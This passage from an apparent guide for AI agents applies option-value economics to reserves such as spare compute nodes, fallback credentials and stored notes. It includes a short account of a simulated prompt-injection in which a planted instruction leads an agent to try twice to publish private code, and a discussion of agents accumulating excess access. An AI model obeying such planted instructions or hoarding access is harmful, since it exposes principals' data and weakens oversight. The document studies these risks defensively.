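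Later economists made the debate more precise. Consumer's surplus is what a good is worth to a person beyond the price they pay for it. Option price is the most that a person would pay in advance for guaranteed access. Option value, in the sense that grew out of Weisbrod's work, is

option price − expected consumer's surplus.

For the principal with $2,500, the spare node has an option price of $193 and an expected surplus of $100, before its rental cost. The $93 difference is insurance value, also called option value. Option value in the real-options sense instead depends on later information, and it can be positive even for a principal who doesn't mind risk. Reiling and Anderson recommend calling that benefit the "irreversibility effect" instead of quasi-option value, to avoid confusing the two.

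In 1967, Millard Long argued that Weisbrod's option value was just consumer's surplus under a new name. Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), in *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus*, argued that it was a separate benefit and always positive for risk-averse people who were unsure whether they would want the good. But Reiling and Anderson point out that this proof assumes a person with a given income is as well off when they want the good and can get it as when they don't want it. Schmalensee showed in 1972 that without such an assumption, option value can be positive, negative or zero.

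A reserve can have a negative insurance value if it pays off when its owner is already doing well. Suppose a principal is equally likely to have $2,500 in a slow month or $25,000 in a busy one, and must pay for a spare before knowing which it will be. If the spare brings in $2,000 in a slow month and nothing in a busy one, its expected benefit is $1,000, but a principal with logarithmic utility would pay about $1,805. If the $2,000 arrives only in a busy month, the expected benefit is still $1,000, but the principal would pay only about $170, because the payment would hurt most in a slow month, when the spare brings in nothing. An agent should therefore not add a premium to every reserve just because its principal is risk-averse.

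Schmalensee recommended using expected surplus in practice because the sign of the correction was uncertain. Daniel Graham (1981) gave conditions for choosing a measure. *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, his reply to critics, restates that option price is appropriate when the people affected are similar, the risk is collective and the costs are certain, as with a fire that would destroy the whole town. The calculation changes when people can trade risks with one another, and Graham (1977) had already examined how markets let them do so. The textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value* reports that economists now generally consider option price the correct measure in theory, although analysts almost always use expected values in practice.

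Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, accepted that an option has no value if sellers can charge every user the full worth of the good. But he thought Weisbrod had identified a real problem, because sellers usually cannot set prices so precisely, and people who benefit from keeping a service available can leave others to pay for it. Ten teams that share one spare node could lose it if each leaves the rent to the others, even if together they would gladly have paid it.

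### Whose aversion to risk should count

Since the principal bears the loss, the agent should normally use the principal's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two ways to design an agent. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits. A proxy would be right to buy a $150 spare for the principal with $2,500 but not for the one with $25,000. An off-the-shelf tool with a fixed attitude might serve one of them badly.

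Developers may have reasons to make an agent risk-averse that have nothing to do with its principal's finances. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AI agents averse to risking resources, so that an agent with bad goals would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a risky attempt at seizing more. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models towards this attitude using short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character. The target was constant absolute risk aversion, for which the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

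CE(X) = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)],

where E denotes the average over all outcomes and α sets the strength of the aversion. With the value they chose, α = 0.01 per dollar, an equal chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. That seems moderately cautious. But if the agent applied the same formula to the running example, it would pay up to $1,700 to remove a 5% chance of losing $2,000. The answer would be the same for a principal with $25 million, because this kind of risk aversion doesn't decline with wealth.

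It therefore matters a great deal whether risk aversion spreads to a principal's money. Dhoot and colleagues found that, in the two Google Gemma models, it carried over strongly to choices about GPU hours and more weakly to money held for a user. The weaker transfer is welcome if the aim is to restrain the agent's own ambitions. However, one of the character descriptions refers to "the resources under my control", which could easily include a principal's budget. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every test item that checked whether it would still take a favourable gamble.

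An agent that is more risk-averse than its principal will hold reserves that the principal would rather not pay for, and each purchase will look prudent by the agent's own standard. An agent that is less risk-averse may leave a small business exposed to a loss that would put it out of business. To see either mistake, a reviewer has to value the reserve using the principal's preferences.

The principal's attitude to risk shouldn't always decide how much protection an agent keeps. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have duties to society as well as to users, and that a reckless user's agent can harm other people. If a failure would expose customers' data, the agent shouldn't go without protection just because the principal is willing to take chances.

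The principal's preferences can also be hard to find out. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's hypothetical choices predict their actual ones poorly, and that different ways of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. Some common pairs of choices can't both maximise expected utility, whatever utilities a person assigns to the sums involved. In a problem that Maurice Allais published in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. People seem to put a special value on certainty, so a principal may pay more to eliminate a 1% risk than to cut an 11% risk to 10%.

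An agent can often avoid estimating a utility function by asking the principal for a spending limit. The question "Would you pay $150 to remove a 5% chance of losing $2,000?" is about option price, and the answer reflects both the expected loss and the insurance value. For a small risk to a wealthy principal, even that question may take more of their time than the answer is worth, and the agent can use the expected loss instead.

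## Option value: what being able to decide later adds

Insurance value comes from the principal's dislike of risk, while option value comes from letting the agent put off a decision until it knows more.

An option is a right, without an obligation, to do something. In finance, a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The holder uses the option if the share is trading above that price and otherwise lets it expire. A real option is the same kind of right over a physical or operational choice, such as whether to build a factory, close a mine or rent a machine. A fallback credential is a real option because the agent may log in with it but doesn't have to.

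### A node reserved for tomorrow

Suppose an agent has a job to run tomorrow that is worth $250 to its principal, before subtracting the cost of a node. Tomorrow's spot price (the price of renting a node on the day) has a 70% chance of being $60 and a 30% chance of being $300. For $40, the agent can buy the right to rent a node tomorrow at $100, whatever the spot price is.

Without the right, the agent waits for the spot price. At $60 it runs the job and the principal gains $190. At $300 the job isn't worth running, so the principal gains nothing. The average is 0.7 × $190, or $133. With the right, the agent still rents at the spot price if it is $60, but at $300 it uses the right and the principal gains $150. Before the fee, the average is now

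0.7 × $190 + 0.3 × $150 = $178.

The right therefore adds $45 and costs $40, for a net gain of $5. The agent has a 70% chance of never using it.

Now suppose the agent has to commit today, before it sees the spot price. The average spot price is $132, so committing to pay it leaves the principal with $118 on average. With the right, the agent would commit to the $100 node and the principal would gain $150. The right adds only $32, which is less than its fee, so the agent shouldn't buy it. The other $13 it added before came from being able to decide later.

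An agent can easily count this $13 twice. If it multiplies the 30% chance of a high price by the $150 that the right would then save, it gets $45. That figure already includes the $13, because the agent has assumed it will use the right only when the price is high. It can record $32 as the expected saving and $13 as option value, or record all $45 as expected loss avoided and add nothing.

### When deciding later is worth something

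An option has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain and information about it arrives before the agent has to choose. If everyone knew that the spot price would be $132, the right would still save $32, but the agent would learn nothing by waiting. If the provider publishes the price only after the agent has committed, the agent can't use it to decide.

The agent must be free to act on what it learns. If the contract obliged it to take the reserved node at $100, the principal would gain $150 at either spot price, only $17 more than the $133 from waiting. Turning the right into an obligation removes $28 of the reservation's value.

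Finally, the resource must be more expensive or impossible to get later in at least some cases. If the spot price never rose above $100, the right would be worthless. This is a mild form of irreversibility, because an agent that turns down the reservation today can't get the same terms tomorrow.

### Forests and factories

Environmental economists worked out much of this reasoning for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. A developer can build on preserved land later, but nobody can fully restore an old forest after clearing it. If people will learn more about the forest's value, keeping it for now has an extra benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Unlike Weisbrod's option value, it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Henry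 (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates option value with a forest that the owner can keep or convert to farmland. If the owner keeps the forest for now, preserving it for good yields a total benefit of 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while converting it later yields 140 in either case. To complete the example with round numbers, suppose the two cases are equally likely and converting the forest today would yield 200.

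An owner who had to settle the forest's fate today would compare 200 from conversion with an average of 190 from permanent preservation, and would convert it. An owner who can wait will preserve the forest if it proves valuable and convert it if it doesn't, for an average of

0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230.

Waiting is therefore best, even though converting today beats preserving the forest forever.

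Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Once the owner has decided not to develop now, the value of learning before the next decision is

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E is the average over what the owner might learn. The first term picks the better choice in each case and then averages. The second averages first and picks one choice for every case. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. The formula works directly in money and needs no utility function.

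Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic model, a firm decides whether to spend a sum it can't recover on a factory that makes one item a year forever. Suppose the factory costs $1,000 and the interest rate is 10%. The item sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50 for good, with equal probability. Building now is worth

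$100 + $100 / 0.10 − $1,000 = $100.

The usual rule is to build if this figure is positive, which leaves out the value of waiting. If the firm waits a year and the price rises, building will be worth $150 + $150 / 0.10 − $1,000, or $650. If the price falls, the firm won't build. Waiting is worth half of $650, discounted by one year, or about $295. A firm that builds now gains $100 but loses the option to wait. Dixit and Pindyck conclude that the lost option should be counted as a cost of the investment.

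Fisher argues that the environmental and business versions are equivalent, because the firm's option to postpone and the information it will gain are each valuable only with the other. The OECD chapter, however, cites a 2014 proof by Christian Traeger that the two versions are related but distinct. The forest example shows how they can differ. Keeping the forest is worth 190 without learning and 230 with it, so learning adds 40. But an owner who couldn't wait and learn would do best to convert at once for 200, so the gain over that choice is only 30. An agent valuing a reserve should use the 30, because it compares the reserve with the best alternative.

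Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption holds for a spot price, which the agent will see tomorrow in any case, but not for something the agent can learn only by trial, such as whether a job will run on an unfamiliar type of machine. In that case, the agent may learn more by renting one machine for an hour than by waiting a week.

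A related claim, that the prospect of learning more should always make people commit less now, is less secure than the formula. The forest's owner chose between all and nothing, but an agent can usually buy any number of computing hours. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some of the conclusions need changing when the decision-maker can choose any level of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the claim holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for people who strongly dislike shifting consumption between periods.

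Evidence on how much these options matter is mixed. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines with the price at which the theory predicts a mine should invest, and found that the theory explained both the size and the timing of investments well. Environmental estimates are scarcer. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which the implied value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey was small and hypothetical, so the Costa Rican result seems the safer guide. It suggests that an agent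 should get the basic costs and probabilities right before refining the option value.

### More uncertainty and less time

For an ordinary call option, a wider spread of possible share prices around the same average raises the option's value or leaves it unchanged, because the holder benefits from the higher prices and doesn't have to buy at the lower ones.

The reserved node usually behaves the same way. If the spot price is certain to be $132, the right adds $32. If the price has a 70% chance of being $90 and a 30% chance of being $230, the average is still $132, but the right adds $39. At $60 and $300, with the same probabilities and average, it adds $45. Widening the gap to $30 and $370 leaves the value at $45, because the agent would abandon the job at any price above $250, so the right can never save the principal more than $150.

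For the same reason, more uncertainty can make the right less valuable, so a volatile price doesn't always justify a reservation. If the spot price is certain to be $240, the right raises the principal's gain from $10 to $150, so it adds $140. If the price is equally likely to be $90 or $390, the average is still $240, but the right adds only $75 on average, because half the time the agent can get a node for less than $100 without using it.

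Options also tend to lose value as they near expiry, because less can happen in the time that remains. Suppose the spot price is now $60, the job can't start until its data arrive in three days, and each day there is a 10% chance that the price jumps to $300 and stays there. The chance of a jump over three days is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%,

so the right to a $100 node is worth about $41. If the price hasn't moved after one day, the right is worth $28.50, and after two days it is worth $15. If the price is still $60 when the job starts, the right is worth nothing. Its value has fallen at every step although the agent has made no mistake.

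The agent can use these figures to decide when to give up a reserve. If the provider offers a $20 refund for cancelling, the agent should keep the right while it is worth $28.50 and cancel once it is worth $15. If the price had jumped on the second day, the right would have been worth $150 and the agent should have kept it. The decision depends on news as well as the time left, because news can raise an option's value faster than the approaching deadline lowers it.

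### Valuing choices that nobody may make

An agent may learn about its principal's preferences as well as prices, since the principal may not yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of alternatives today and pick one item from it later.

A person who knew exactly what they would want later would value a set by its best item. Adding anything worse would make no difference, and combining two sets could never be better than having the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combination to be strictly better than either set alone. He assumed only that a set is at least as good as any smaller set it contains, along with a consistency condition. He then showed that such a person acts as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. With probabilities added, the value of a set M takes the form

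V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where p(s) is the probability of having taste s, u(x, s) is how good item x is to someone with that taste, and max picks the best item in M.

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel for next month. There is an 80% chance that the principal will want to stay near the station and a 20% chance that they will want the beach. The hotel they want is worth $50 to them and the other is worth $10. A booking near the station alone is worth

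0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $10 = $42,

and one near the beach is worth $18. Holding both until the principal decides is worth $50. The beach booking therefore adds $8, though four times out of five the agent will cancel it. If keeping it open costs more than $8, including the cost to a hotel that turns other guests away, the agent should book only the station.

Many different lists of possible tastes can explain the same choices in Kreps's model. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) enlarged the range of choices a person could face and found conditions under which only one list fits. It also followed up on Kreps's later suggestion that the model could describe unforeseen contingencies. A principal may not be able to name everything that could go wrong with a trip but still know that they would pay $10 for a ticket they can change. Asking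 for a spending limit therefore works even when nobody can list the events it is meant to cover.

Both theorems take a person's preferences as given and derive beliefs that would make sense of them, so neither shows that a preference for flexibility is wise. An agent that always favoured a larger set of options could satisfy Kreps's conditions even if the extra options were useless or harmful to its principal. Kreps's assumption also leaves out the burden of keeping options available, and ignoring that burden could make option value seem to justify unlimited accumulation.

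Dekel and colleagues dropped the assumption that a larger set of options is always at least as good as a smaller one, and allowed people to sometimes prefer commitment. Someone trying to save, for example, might choose an account that blocks early withdrawals. An agent's access to the production database might likewise have negative value for a principal who expects the agent to misuse it under pressure, even if the access cost nothing and would occasionally be useful.

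### Waiting to acquire is also an option

An agent that acquires a resource now gives up the chance to learn whether it will need the resource and what it will cost later. Suppose that, besides reserving a node or waiting for the spot price, the agent in the reservation example could rent tomorrow's node today for $130, with no refund. After all fees, the principal would gain:

| Choice today | Spot price is $60 (70%) | Spot price is $300 (30%) | Average |
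|---|---|---|---|
| Rent now for $130 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Wait for the spot price | $190 | $0 | $133 |
| Reserve for $40 | $150 | $110 | $138 |

Renting now is worse than waiting, because the agent loses the chance to pay only $60. It is still worth $120, which makes it better than doing without the node and slightly better than committing in advance to pay the spot price. With a full refund, renting now would be worth $169 and would be the best option, because the agent could cancel whenever the spot price was low.

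Reserving beats waiting by only $5. If the fee rose to $46, or the chance of a high price fell to 25%, the agent should wait. The case for holding a resource weakens as the resource becomes easier to get on demand. If a node were always available at $60, both the reservation and the early rental would waste money.

Falling prices strengthen the case for waiting. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of running a language model of a given ability fell about tenfold a year, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. (A token is a short piece of text, typically three or four characters.) Suppose an agent expects to need tokens in a year that would cost $100 today. If the price falls tenfold again, they will cost $10, so the agent should buy them in advance only at a discount of more than 90%. The trend may not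 continue, and it is a poor guide to the price of a particular machine during a shortage, so a principal who needs capacity on a fixed date may still want to reserve it.

Waiting can also let harm build up. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should delay action on climate change until scientists know more. Delay keeps open the option of not spending money on emission cuts, which may be impossible to recover, but it can close off the option of preventing warming that may be impossible to reverse. Similarly, an agent that puts off getting a fallback credential avoids the risk of holding it, but if the main password stops working overnight, there may be nobody available to issue a replacement. The agent should compare the losses from acquiring the credential too early and too late.

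### Paying to keep a way back to the evidence

An agent faces the same choice with its records. It can store the details of past work, or brief notes and a way to look up the rest. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses when each is worthwhile.

Deciding later can greatly reduce what an agent has to store. If it must write its notes before it knows which of eight independent yes-or-no facts someone will ask about, it has to record all eight to be sure of answering correctly. If it can reread the original records after hearing the question, it only needs to record the one answer. A note that gives only a location can also be valuable. If the answer is in one of four unlabelled files, knowing which file reveals nothing about the answer but cuts the average number of files the agent has to open from 2.5 to one.

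Lin and colleagues compare storing a fact with storing only its location and looking it up when needed. In arbitrary units, storing the fact costs 1, storing its location costs 0.1, and looking it up costs 0.02. If the agent will need the fact 90% of the time, an error costs 1, and the lookup always works, relying on the lookup costs 0.118 in total, so the agent should store only the location. If the fact has a 1% chance of being needed, an error costs 1,000, and the lookup fails 20% of the time, relying on the lookup costs about 2.1. The agent should then store the fact, even though it will almost certainly never use it.

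They call the ability to look something up later a priced recovery option. Their result covers a single future decision. It assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what others will ask of it, that keeping the option leaves its existing notes and choices intact, that it sees the request before deciding whether to look something up, and that it makes the best use of the information it has. Costs and losses must be in the same unit.

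Let W stand for everything the agent knows once the request arrives. Write G(W) for the amount by which a lookup would reduce its expected loss, c(W) for the price of the lookup, and c₀ for the cost of keeping the option available. The net value of the option is

E[max(G(W) − c(W), 0)] − c₀.

For each possible W, the agent either acts on its notes or does a lookup, whichever leaves it better off. The option therefore saves G(W) − c(W) when that is positive and nothing otherwise, and averaging over W proves the formula. The same reasoning applies to the reserved node. At a spot price of $300, using the right brings in $250 for $100, a saving of $150. At $60, the agent doesn't use the right, because it would pay $100 for a node it could get for $60. The average saving is $45, or $5 after the $40 fee.

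Lin and colleagues apply the formula to three linked projects. The first may or may not be finished, and the second has an audit receipt that may or may not be valid. The third, a joint release, can go ahead only if the first project is finished and the receipt is valid. Each of these two conditions has a 50% chance of being true. When the losses are scaled to dollars, a mistake about either of the first two projects costs $80 and a mistake about the release costs $160. The agent's notes record whether the first project is finished, but the agent has to pay $80 for a lookup to learn whether the receipt is valid. Keeping the lookup available costs $10.

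If the first project is unfinished, the release can't go ahead whatever the receipt shows. The lookup then only prevents a 50% chance of an $80 mistake, which is worth $40, so the agent should skip it because it costs $80. If the project is finished, the receipt also settles the release, and the lookup is worth half of $240, or $120, which is $40 more than it costs. Since the project is finished half the time, the option is worth $20 on average, or $10 after the $10 cost of keeping it.

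An agent that always paid for the lookup would spend $90 to avoid an expected loss of $80, so the option is worth having only if the agent is willing to leave it unused. If the lookup fails more than one time in six, the agent shouldn't pay to keep it available. But an agent that has already paid should still use it when the first project is finished, as long as it fails less than one time in three. Lin and colleagues also subtract any harm from deleting useful notes to make room for the option.

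The researchers checked the formula by trying every possible choice in 1,875 small decision problems. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that a language model can judge when a lookup is worthwhile. They also tested two models on 3,075 questions about long conversations, with and without retrieved evidence. On one set of questions, adding the evidence to the saved notes raised one model's score from 0.388 to 0.598 and the other's from 0.450 to 0.642. On another set, the gains were only 0.015 and 0.039, and the smaller one could have been due to chance.

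These uneven gains suggest that selective lookups could save money, but the retrieval conditions in these experiments supplied evidence for every question, so the models never had to decide whether to pay for it. Lin and colleagues propose a test in which an agent learns of a new objective after writing its notes, estimates what a lookup would be worth, and chooses whether to pay. They would compare this agent with one that always looks things up and another that rereads the whole history.

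## What reduces a reserve's value: failure when called and the cost of holding it

The running example assumed that the spare node always works and that holding it costs the principal only the $40 rent. For real reserves, both assumptions are often false. A spare may be broken when the agent needs it, and keeping it may cost the principal or somebody else much more than the rent.

### When the spare doesn't work

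A reserve's readiness is the probability that it works when the agent draws on it. If the spare node works in only 90% of calls, the gain from renting it falls from $60 to $50:

0.05 × 0.9 × $2,000 − $40 = $50.

The spare is still worth renting as long as it works more than 40% of the time.

This calculation assumes that whatever breaks the main node leaves the spare alone. In a common-cause failure, such as the power fault mentioned earlier, one event disables several components together. Suppose that half of all primary failures also disable the spare, and that the spare works in 90% of the rest. The gain is then

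0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $2,000 − $40 = $5.

Ordinary unreliability cost the principal $10, and the shared cause costs another $45.

Adding spares helps much less than one might expect. If failures are independent, a second spare matters only when the main node fails and the first spare doesn't work. It therefore adds 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $9, and costs $40. In general, let p be the chance that the main node fails, L the loss, r the readiness of each spare, and c the share of primary failures that disable every spare. With n spares, the expected loss avoided is

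p × L × (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

More spares bring the last factor closer to 1 but leave c unchanged:

| Spares | Loss avoided if c = 0 | Loss avoided if c = 0.5 | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.00 | $45.00 | $40 |
| 2 | $99.00 | $49.50 | $80 |
| 3 | $99.90 | $49.95 | $120 |

If a shared cause is behind half the failures, identical spares can't be worth more than $50 in total, however many the agent holds. A spare in another building, which the shared cause can't affect, would be worth $49.50 even to an agent that already had one in the same rack. But the agent would do better to keep only the distant spare, which would gain it $50 after holding costs, compared with $14.50 for keeping both.

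It can be hard to tell whether two resources are really separate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reminds analysts that equipment from different manufacturers can have the same design. Two cloud companies may also rent space in the same data centre. The NRC's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of failure reports from power plants to estimate how often components fail together. An agent will rarely see enough failures of its own to make such estimates, so it should list what its main resource and its reserve both depend on.

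### Evidence from standby generators

Emergency diesel generators are a good source of data on readiness because most of them run for less than 100 hours a year. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, warn that planners often treat backup generators as perfectly reliable. Others follow a rule such as "N+1", which calls for one more generator than the load requires, without asking how reliable each one is. The chance that a generator will carry its load through an outage of t hours is

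A × (1 − F) × e^(−t/M),

where A is the chance that it isn't out of service when the outage begins, F is the chance that it fails to start, and M is its average running time before a failure.

For a well-maintained generator, Marqusee and Stringer recommend 99.5% for A and 1,100 hours for M, and they expect F to be about 1%. Those figures give a 98% chance of lasting an eight-hour outage and a 73% chance of lasting two weeks. Poor maintenance can raise F to 2% and cut M to 50 hours. Even if A stayed the same, such a generator would have an 83% chance of lasting eight hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting two weeks.

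*Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* gives a somewhat higher figure of 80% for a single well-maintained generator over two weeks. The gap is within the uncertainty, since Marqusee and Stringer put M between 800 and 2,400 hours. On either estimate, a reserve's readiness depends on how long it is needed. For example, a fallback credential that works perfectly but expires after an hour may be useless for a six-hour job.

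Adding backup units does not make up for poor maintenance. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that poorly maintained generators could not meet the needs of military bases, no matter how engineers arranged them.

### Testing as a way to buy readiness

A test can reveal a fault while there is still time to repair it. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) reports that generators in the main emergency power systems of US nuclear plants failed to start 282 times in 105,430 attempts from 1998 to 2022, or about 0.27% of the time. Tests typically account for over 95% of the demands on these generators and reveal most of the failures. Finding a fault only during a blackout would be much worse, because an unplanned repair has a 61% chance of taking more than eight hours, by Ma's estimate.

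Tests would be of little use if generators behaved differently in emergencies. Ma checked whether they did, using unplanned losses of power between 2003 and 2022. The generators started all 597 times, failed once in 347 attempts to take up the load, and failed four times in 5,346 further hours of running. These results are consistent with the industry averages, which come mostly from tests, but with so few failures the comparison could easily miss a small difference.

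Testing can also reduce readiness, because a generator may be unavailable during a test. In 2022, the average chance that a generator would fail to complete an eight-hour run was about 2.2%. More than half of that risk came from time out of service for testing, maintenance or repair.

In the running example, suppose that a $5 test before the job lets the agent find and replace a faulty spare, which raises readiness from 90% to 98%. The test is worth 0.05 × 0.08 × $2,000, or $8. A second spare would add slightly more value but cost eight times as much as the test.

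Testing matters more the longer an agent keeps a reserve. Suppose a fallback credential has a 2% chance each week of failing unnoticed, perhaps because an administrator has changed the account's settings. After a year without a test, the chance that it still works is only 35%. An agent that tests it every week and has any fault repaired at once keeps that chance at 98% or higher.

However, a test shows only that the reserve works under the conditions of the test. If an agent's main and fallback credentials both depend on the same identity provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other systems, both will pass tests while the provider is running and both may fail when it goes down. Expiry dates can create the same problem. Two 90-day tokens issued on the same morning will expire together, so the agent should ask for different expiry dates.

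### What a reserve costs to hold

Rent is the easiest holding cost to see because it appears on a bill. Holding a reserve also keeps other users from using that capacity, and a credential can be stolen or misused for as long as it remains valid.

The principal can also lose oversight of the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a person should be able to trace every consequential action to a human who delegated it, limit it to what that human allowed, and contest it afterwards. They favour checking the agent's authority each time it uses a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. An agent that keeps spare access can act without asking, so the principal loses a chance to object. This loss is hard to express in dollars, so a principal may prefer to forbid some holdings outright.

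The cost of holding one resource can also depend on what else the agent holds. Parkinson and colleagues consider three things an agent might have in one session: private data, content from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out or change things elsewhere. The GitHub attack described earlier was possible because the agent had all three. In the pricing scheme they propose, extra access costs 1.5 times the base rate when a session involves one of the three and three times the base rate when it involves two. The system refuses, at any price, access that would combine all three. A fallback credential for private files is therefore more expensive for an agent that reads messages from the public than for one that doesn't.

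An agent that doesn't bear these costs will tend to hold too much. Suppose each spare node rents for $40 and is ready 90% of the time, and failures are independent, but the agent's performance score reflects only a fifth of the rent. The agent counts each spare as costing $8, so it reserves a second one to avoid an expected loss of $9. The principal pays the full $40 and ends up $31 worse off. This is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A strong incentive to finish its task is enough to make an agent behave this way, even if it has no desire for power.

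One remedy is to charge the agent for what it holds, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget. In their scheme, a separate system therefore withdraws all extra access when the budget runs out. Over any period, the agent's extra access, measured by how powerful it is and how long the agent holds it, can't exceed the opening budget plus any refills and approved additions. This limit holds even if the agent ignores the charges, apart from short delays in cancelling credentials. It doesn't limit harm in the same way, since a leak can take seconds. An attacker could also trick the agent into spending its budget, leaving it without access it needs for legitimate work.

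### Resale and early release

An owner can reduce the cost of a reserve by letting someone else use it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes this happening among companies that may have committed to more rented servers than they required. In the running example, suppose the agent can sublet the spare for $25 whenever the main node doesn't fail. The average holding cost falls from $40 to

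$40 − 0.95 × $25 = $16.25.

A second spare would still cost about $15 after subletting, so its $9 benefit would not justify it.

Subletting pays only if the agent can get the node back quickly. If the other user's work delayed the handover so often that readiness fell from 90% to 60%, the principal would lose $30 of protection to earn $23.75. But regular use makes some equipment readier. NREL found that generators that also provide other services have lower net costs than backup-only generators and are more reliable because they run more often. Noise, air quality and permits can still make an emergency-only generator the better choice.

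An agent usually can't rent out a credential, but it can return one. Parkinson and colleagues show this with a simulated coding agent that has to repair a failing build. The agent first gets permission to read the code, asks for permission to change it only after finding the fault, and returns both permissions when it finishes. It holds write access for six minutes and uses 93 units of its budget. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. The researchers chose these figures to illustrate the scheme.

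Returning access does not erase what the agent has already read, so the proposed scheme still treats a session as containing private data after the agent gives up access to that data. In another simulated task, a planted instruction leads the agent to read private code and try twice to publish it. The system refuses both times, even after withdrawing the agent's access to the code, because the agent could still have a copy in its working memory.

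### Unused permissions and dormant agents

Existing systems contain a great deal of access that nobody uses. The finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, comes from a Microsoft blog post of March 2023 about the company's own report on cloud permissions. Microsoft sells software for managing identities, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Parkinson and colleagues also cite academic research by Koishybayev and others, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. (A workflow is a set of automated steps, such as testing new code.)

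Microsoft's figure is the share of permissions that identities used, while the other is the share of workflows with excess privileges and doesn't measure how large or dangerous the excess was. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that excess access persists because the people and programs that hold it mostly never use it. It causes them no trouble, so there is little reason to give it up.

Agents can leave access behind in the same way. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* described a report by Arrakis Security, which had examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days, but they kept their credentials and connections. About a quarter of the dormant agents accepted requests without checking who had sent them, so anyone outside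 the company who knew the right web address could start some of them. Of all the agents, 19% had keys or tokens that never expired. The chief executive of Arrakis blamed a lack of ownership, since an agent's access stays in place when no one is responsible for the agent.

Arrakis is a security vendor, and its customers may not be typical of companies that use agents. The 60-day figure also includes some agents that work as intended but run only once a quarter. The 180-day figure excludes those agents but could still include ones that a company keeps for emergencies. Even an emergency agent should have a named owner and a secure way to start it.

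### Standing access or access on demand

An agent can keep a fallback credential throughout a task (standing access) or request one only when the main credential fails. Requesting it later avoids most of the exposure, but it works only if the issuing service is running.

Suppose an agent has to file a report by the end of the day. There is a 1.5% chance that its main credential stops working because of a fault in the credential itself, and a separate 0.5% chance that it is blocked by an outage at the identity provider, which also issues new credentials. Missing the deadline would cost the principal $1,000. A standing fallback has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen each day, and a theft would cost $100,000, so holding it costs $10 a day on average.

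If the fallback depends on the same provider, it avoids an expected loss of $15, for a net value of $5. A one-hour credential issued on demand also avoids $15, but it exists so rarely and briefly that its average exposure costs less than a cent. A standing fallback that works without the provider avoids the full $20, for a net value of $10. The comparison changes if missing the deadline would cost $5,000:

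| Fallback | Net value if the loss is $1,000 | Net value if the loss is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, same provider | $5 | $65 |
| On demand, same provider | $15 | $75 |
| Standing, independent of the provider | $10 | $90 |

In this example, the standing fallback that depends on the provider is never the best choice. The independent one is better than access on demand only if the chance that the main credential and the issuing service fail together, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the extra cost of exposure. That requires a loss of more than $2,000. Someone must also cancel the fallback after the deadline, because leaving it in place for another 180 days would cost an average of $1,800 without protecting anything.

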